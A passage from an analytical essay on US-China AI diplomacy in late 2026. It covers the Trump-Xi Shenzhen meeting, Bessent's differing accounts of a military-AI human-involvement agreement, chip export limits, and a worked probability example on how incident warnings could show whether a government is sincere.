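Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the September negotiations, said in November that work on a new round had begun. He wanted the two countries to show they could combine competition with responsible leadership, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). On 24 November, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese news service Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Abiri, who had earlier criticised the use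 of race talk to argue against regulation, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

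Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the commitment as covering "any military decisions" and then only "major" military actions, which is much narrower. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general phrase about human control but no such agreement. By contrast, when Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment.

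### Cooperative words beside rival ones

In that interview Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two messages are compatible, because a government can want the best AI and also want people to decide when to use force. Bessent made a similar point when he insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement.

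Friendly words combined with talk of keeping the lead may be slightly more credible than friendly words alone, because a government trying to lull its rival would have reason to leave out the talk of keeping its lead. But Bessent was speaking on American television, where such talk would reassure people who feared he had conceded too much. A Chinese listener therefore cannot tell whether he was being frank with Beijing or reassuring Americans.

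The messages conflict more when they concern the same choice. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed robust regulation. Both could sincerely want AI to stay under human control and still disagree about whether governments should impose rules to keep it there. The new limits on renting American chips, which the Commerce Department announced three days before the meeting, affected Chinese companies regardless of what either leader said about cooperation. Officials would probably remember the limits if they already distrusted the other side and the promise of talks if they hoped for cooperation.

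The incident channel could produce better evidence than any of these statements. Warning a rival about a serious failure is embarrassing and may reveal something about the system that failed, so a government that did not intend to cooperate would be less willing to do it. Suppose an analyst sees a 50% chance that the other government is sincere about sharing warnings. If 95% of sincere governments and 90% of insincere ones would sign the September agreement, a signature raises that estimate only to about 51%. If a sincere government would report 70% of serious incidents and an insincere one 20%, the first real warning would raise the estimate from 50% to about 78%.

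A government's silence after a serious incident would lower the estimate from 50% to about 27%, but only if the analyst learned about the incident some other way. The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as serious, because otherwise a government that kept quiet could say the incident was too small to report.
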